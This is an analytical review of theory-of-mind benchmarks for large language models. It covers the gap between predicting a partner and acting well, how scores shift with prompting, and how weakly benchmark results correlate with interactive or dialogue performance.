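Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that the important distinction is between predicting a partner and adapting to one. They call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind, in which they include inferences about beliefs, desires and intentions. "Functional" theory of mind is the ability to respond rationally to a particular partner's behaviour. On this view, a model could do well on belief, desire and intention reasoning and still adapt poorly to a partner.

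In their simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers asked each model for its own move and, in a separate prompt, for a prediction of the partner's. They measured the quality of play by regret:

**regret per round = (reward from the best strategy − reward the model earned) ÷ number of rounds**

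Playing at random earns 0 on average and the best strategy earns 1, so random play has a regret of 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

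Llama 2 predicted the partner's move almost every time but played no better than chance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly but often predicted the partner's move wrongly.

The prediction scores are weak evidence of mental-state reasoning, because after twenty rounds of "rock" a model only has to continue the pattern. They also depend heavily on the prompt. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when the researchers phrased the prediction as a question, and to 33.5%, about chance, when they asked the model to reason first.

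Low regret is not evidence that a model reasons about mental states either. The learning program played very well by keeping a table of moves and rewards, without representing anyone's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves rather than the method used. Regret can also reflect a model's disposition, since a model that tends to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma earns less than it could.

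### Whether the failure lies in planning

A model that predicts "rock" and then plays scissors may understand its partner but be bad at choosing moves. One of Riemer and colleagues' own experiments supports this explanation. They told Llama 3 70B the partner's next move, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was still 0.24, three times the learning program's. Without the record of earlier rounds, its regret rose to 1.28, worse than random play, even though the model had both the partner's move and the payoffs.

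In the prisoner's dilemma, removing either the record or the payoffs improved Llama 3's play considerably. Riemer and colleagues therefore suspect that the model reasons poorly over long prompts, which is a general weakness.

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations for gaps like these: the model lacks the ability, has it but does not use it spontaneously, or represents the partner's mental state without connecting it to the choice of action. The results in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) favour the third explanation. Models often failed to turn accurate beliefs into good moves, even when they had already stated those beliefs.

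The same weakness appears in tasks that do not involve reasoning about other minds. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) compared leading models with a program that received the same observations, and found that the models failed mainly at deciding what to do, not at estimating the state of the world.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan how to give characters particular beliefs by sending them to different rooms, which controlled what the characters saw. The best models could do this, and were more likely to succeed when the aim was not to deceive.

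A control experiment could replace the partner with a machine that always pays out on the same button. A model that failed to exploit the machine would have a problem with planning, while one that failed only with the partner might have trouble reasoning about people. This distinction matters more to a developer trying to fix the model than to someone who needs a working assistant, because either fault would lead to the same mistake for the user.

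### Knowing what someone knows and predicting what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord et al., 2024) asks three questions about each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. Is she likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report them? If she pays, is that reasonable? Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

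| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 79.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 | 79.7 |

GPT-5 is the newest model with published scores for each question. Chung and colleagues tested newer models on 891 of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0% and GPT-5.6-Luna 49.7%. They published only the totals for these two models, so we can't tell which questions each one got wrong.

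Gu and colleagues call the second and third questions "applied" theory of mind. Predicting what Mary will do is still literal theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definition, because the model is not choosing its own action. SimpleToM therefore shows a gap between two kinds of answer, not between a model's answers and its behaviour.

An answering habit may explain part of the gap, just as one may explain OpenJev-0.6B's low awareness scores. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a habit of answering negatively would raise the first score and lower the third. The third question is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy food is a bad outcome even for someone who acted sensibly.

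A habit of answering "no" cannot explain the errors about behaviour, because those questions offer a choice between two actions. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even though the neighbour could not know the snake was there.

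Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knows raised its score from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour questions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement questions. With the same reminder, GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. This resembles the director task, where Gemini 3.5 Flash used the director's view only after it was asked about that view.

Adding a question about awareness to the prompt may improve answers to behaviour questions more than also supplying its answer. Chung and colleagues gave Jev 200 behaviour questions from SimpleToM, and it got 65.0% right. Adding the awareness question without an answer raised this to 80.5%, and adding Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. Jev made exactly the same choices when the supplied answer was always "no", so the gain from adding the answer did not depend on judging each story separately.

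*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) recommends separate scores for recognising mental states and applying them. In the paper's test of SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.5%, scoring 99.4% on what people know, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered the judgement score to 14.0%, so behaviour and judgement should also be scored separately.

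However, such a profile can change with the testing method. When Gu and colleagues tested the same model, it scored 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% on the three questions, and its judgement score was twice as high as in the other test. The gap also varies between benchmarks. Saxena and colleagues found differences of 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM but at most 8.5 on OpenToM, and on DynToM one model did better on the applied questions.

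### Answering questions and completing tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with its actions in the same situation. The benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated house, where two or more agents, all run by the model, must move objects or open appliances. Each agent has private information, access to only some rooms and a limited number of messages. An agent might know which cabinet a bowl belongs in but be unable to reach it, so it has to tell a teammate who can.

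The functional score is the share of attempts in which the agents complete the physical task. For the literal score, the researchers ask at the end what one agent knows, such as whether the fridge is open. They ran seven models three times on each task in a standard set and a hard set. The published percentages imply that the main comparison used 40 tasks from each set.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: questions correct | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: questions correct |
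|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that on the hard set the models scored 0% on tasks and 45.0% on questions. However, the 0% requires success in all three runs, while the 45.0% is an average over single runs. The models scored about 5% on tasks and 45% on questions when both are averaged over single runs, and 0% and 16% when both require success in all three. The gap is large on either measure, but on the standard set the models averaged 19% on both tasks and questions.

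The researchers' method for making the hard set probably widened the gap. A language model wrote new tasks after seeing examples. Other models had failed to complete 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. This process favours tasks that are hard to complete, but it doesn't select for questions that are hard to answer. Every model did better on the hard set's questions than on the standard set's.

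The timing of the questions also matters, because an agent that correctly reports a teammate's knowledge at the end of a task may have learned it too late to act on it.

To check that the physical tasks were manageable, the researchers rejected any that agents could not complete when they had all the information. This rules out some planning problems, but not problems in planning whom to tell and when. Of 40 failures they examined, they attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, the only agent that knew the right table first messaged a teammate it was not allowed to contact, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could reach. This could equally be a failure to follow the rules or a failure to understand the teammates. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from failures of multi-agent systems, also cautions that some coordination failures come from protocols, tools or system design.

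Across the seven models, question and task scores correlate at about .63 on the standard set and .25 on the hard set, calculated from the published averages. Neither correlation is statistically significant, which would require about .75 with seven models. Three models had missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures on both measures. This could make the two scores look more closely related than they are.

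### Whether better test scores improve conversations

Models differ in general ability, so it is hard to tell from correlations across them whether improving theory of mind would improve behaviour. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, instead modified GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B and compared each with its original version. They used two kinds of prompt, one asking the model to anticipate the user's needs and the other asking it to take the user's perspective. They also used two kinds of further training, but applied one of them, reinforcement learning, only to Llama.

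No technique produced a significant improvement in simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding or editing. In emotional-support conversations, the best technique raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's ratings for ethics, by up to 0.40.

The gains in emotional support may not come from better theory of mind, because the prompt about anticipating needs also included an instruction to be "helpful, engaging, and supportive", which could raise empathy ratings on its own. For a fair comparison, the original model would need the same instruction.

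The researchers then recruited 100 people to discuss a personal difficulty, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, each person ranked anonymous replies from the versions of one model and continued the conversation from their favourite. The researchers measured agreement between people's rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was .015 for GPT-4o (p = .52) and .004 for Llama (p = .94).

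These values imply that the average correlation between two people's rankings was almost exactly zero. The published statistics also imply about 50 people per model, enough for a W as low as about .05 to be significant, so the test would have detected a strong shared preference. People with different needs could still each have had a real preference for a different version.

Reinforcement learning produced the largest known gain on stories, raising Llama's score on a version of ToMi from 60.5% to 80.6%. But people ranked the resulting version of Llama first only 11.3% of the time, the lowest share of the five versions, and its average rank was almost the same as the original model's.

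Gong and colleagues compare whole techniques and leave a breakdown by component to later research, so their results cannot show whether improving desire reasoning, for instance, would help more than improving belief attribution. People also tested the models only on emotional support, so their rankings don't show how well the models would help someone with code.

### Benchmark scores and dialogue games

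In a Japanese conference paper, Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) examined whether theory of mind benchmarks are related to dialogue ability. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, on FANToM, ToMBench and Hi-ToM. The models also played six dialogue games, mostly with copies of themselves. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain other words, and in MutualFriends two players compare lists to find a friend they share.

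Total scores correlated with the average game score at .85 for FANToM, .66 for ToMBench and .45 for Hi-ToM. Approximate 95% intervals, calculated from these figures, run from .27 to .98 for FANToM and from −.46 to .90 for Hi-ToM. The study included too few models to establish that FANToM is the better predictor.

Iseno and colleagues also calculated correlations for parts of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Total score | First-order beliefs | Second-order beliefs |
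|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | .85 | .91 | .75 |
| ToMBench | .66 | .78 | −.02 |
| Hi-ToM | .45 | .80 | −.08 |

An aggregate score can predict behaviour less well than one of its parts. On all three benchmarks, first-order belief scores correlated more strongly with performance in the games than total scores did. Hi-ToM's total includes questions about beliefs up to the fourth order, and scores on those above the first order had almost no correlation with performance in the games, or a slightly negative one.

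The result may have little to do with theory of mind. Hi-ToM's control questions correlated with the games at .84, slightly more than first-order belief questions did. FANToM also correlated at .89 with Wordle, a word-guessing game that people usually play alone. General ability could explain both figures. Question format also matters. FANToM's direct questions about beliefs correlated with the games at .87, but its questions about who could answer something correlated at only .59, although both need the same inference.

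None of these studies tests whether separate scores for belief, desire and intention predict behaviour better than an aggregate. Iseno and colleagues come closest, but they divide the benchmarks by question format and order of belief. With only seven models, even a large difference between two correlations could be due to chance.

Seven models would also be far too few to test three axes together. Three scores unrelated to behaviour would still appear to explain 3 ÷ (7 − 1) = 50% of its variation on average, and one such score 17%. The axes would therefore seem to predict behaviour better than the aggregate even if neither predicted it at all. With 60 models, the figures would fall to about 5% and 2%. Researchers would also need to fit the predictions on some models, check them on others, and include scores on control questions.
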